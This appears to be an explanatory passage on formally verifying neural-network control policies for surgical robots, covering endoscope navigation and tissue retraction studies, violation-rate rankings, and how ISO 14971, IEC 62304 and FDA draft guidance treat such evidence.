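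They avoided the difficulty of specifying camera images by reducing each image to a 4 × 4 grid of brightness values between 0 and 1. The network therefore has only 16 inputs. A nearby wall reflects the light and looks bright, so the specification for the upper wall is

top four squares between 0.8 and 1, all others between 0 and 0.6 ⇒ the network does not choose "up"

There are similar specifications for the other three directions. None of them requires a model of the colon.

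Corsi and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with a constrained version that also limits the expected amount of contact with the wall. They trained 5,000 policies (networks that choose actions) from different random starting points, then used the verifier VeriNet to check the best 300 from each method. The table shows how many of these policies have a violation.

| Specification | Ordinary training | Constrained training |
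|---|---|---|
| Bright above: don't turn up | 300 | 221 |
| Bright below: don't turn down | 246 | 198 |
| Bright on the left: don't turn left | 80 | 53 |
| Bright on the right: don't turn right | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies without any violation** | **0** | **3** |

Ordinary tests would not have revealed this difference, because both methods reached the end of every simulated colon. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the policies rarely met a bright upper wall during training and so never learned to avoid it. In one case, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 turned a safe action into an unsafe one.

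If the four results were independent, about 10 of the 300 constrained policies would have passed all four checks. Only three did, so policies that avoid one wall seem more likely to steer into another. Stricter training may not solve the problem, since Marzari notes in his thesis that tightening the limit on wall contact often makes the policy perform worse without making it meet the specification.

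The selection used only yes-or-no verdicts, which worked because three policies passed. With ordinary training alone, no policy would have passed. Corsi and colleagues don't report how long the verification took.

The three policies are also proven safe only for inputs that meet the preconditions of the four specifications, which together cover about one in 72,000 possible brightness patterns. If one square has a brightness of 0.7, for example, none of the specifications applies. The patterns are not equally likely, so the preconditions may cover a much larger share of real images, but the proof doesn't show how the policy behaves as the endoscope gradually approaches a wall.

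### Choosing by violation rate

Several of the same researchers had used violation rates for an earlier surgical task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues trained networks to move a robotic gripper to the fat around a kidney, grasp it and lift it to expose a tumor. They used eleven properties to describe the limits of a safe workspace, and computed the violation rate for each by splitting the inputs into boxes.

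They trained six policies, which differ in how many of the properties the training enforced. In the table, the "spine" column lists the violation rate for the limit that keeps the arm away from the spine.

| Properties enforced in training | Properties violated | Average violation rate | Spine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 2 | 3.07% | 24.4% |
| First group | 3 | 14.52% | 0% |
| Last group | 5 | 15.24% | 86.7% |
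| Middle group | 5 | 19.65% | 14.0% |
| None | 7 | 27.02% | 91.4% |
| All 11, training stopped early | 8 | 39.31% | 32.0% |

Every policy violates at least two properties, so all six would fail a single yes-or-no check. Ranking them by average violation rate puts the first policy on top. Ranking them by number of violated properties gives the same order, except that the third and fourth policies tie, so in this case an engineer could have gotten almost the whole ranking from eleven yes-or-no checks per policy.

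The average also gives every property the same weight, one eleventh. The first policy has the lowest average but violates the spine limit on 24.4% of inputs, while the second never violates it. If the spine limit had more than about 38% of the total weight, the second policy would have the lower weighted average. Pore and colleagues recognize that some properties matter more than others and suggest adding weights in future work.

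They call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation, but an unweighted rate can't guarantee this. The first policy rarely entered violating states in 1,000 simulated runs, so its violation rate in use is probably lower than 3.07%.

Marzari's thesis also uses violation rates during training. When a mobile robot collides with something, the method samples similar situations, estimates how often the policy would repeat the unsafe action, and lowers the policy's reward accordingly. The training algorithm can use this estimate to detect improvement before the policy is completely safe, which a safe-or-unsafe verdict would not allow.

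### What medical-device rules ask for

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers often calculate the probability of harm by multiplying the probability of a hazardous situation by the probability that the situation leads to harm. For example, if an insulin controller gives a dose at low glucose once in 10,000 days of use, and one such dose in 20 causes serious harm, serious harm occurs once in 200,000 days. A weighted count can help estimate the first probability, but the second requires clinical data. The standard doesn't set a general limit for acceptable risk, so the manufacturer has to justify one.

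A model count is less useful under IEC 62304, the standard for medical-device software. The standard assigns software to class A, B or C by the severity of the possible harm, and class C, which covers death and serious injury, has the strictest development requirements. When classifying software, the manufacturer has to assume a 100% probability of failure because there is no agreed method for estimating the true probability. A violation rate of one in a billion therefore doesn't lower the class, and neither does a proof that no violations exist. A safeguard outside the software can lower it, such as separate hardware that stops the pump when glucose is low.

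The FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. In it, the agency asks manufacturers to describe their training and test data, report performance on independent data with a measure of uncertainty, and plan how they will monitor the device in use. The agency also asks for results by subgroup, such as age and sex, which can reveal some differences that don't show up in an average. It doesn't ask for formal proofs, but a manufacturer could submit one as additional evidence.

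Such a proof applies only to the exact weights that the verifier checked, so a retrained controller needs a new one. The FDA allows manufacturers to get advance approval for planned changes to an AI-enabled device if they describe how they will test each change. A manufacturer could include verification among those tests and release an updated controller only if the verifier again finds no violation.
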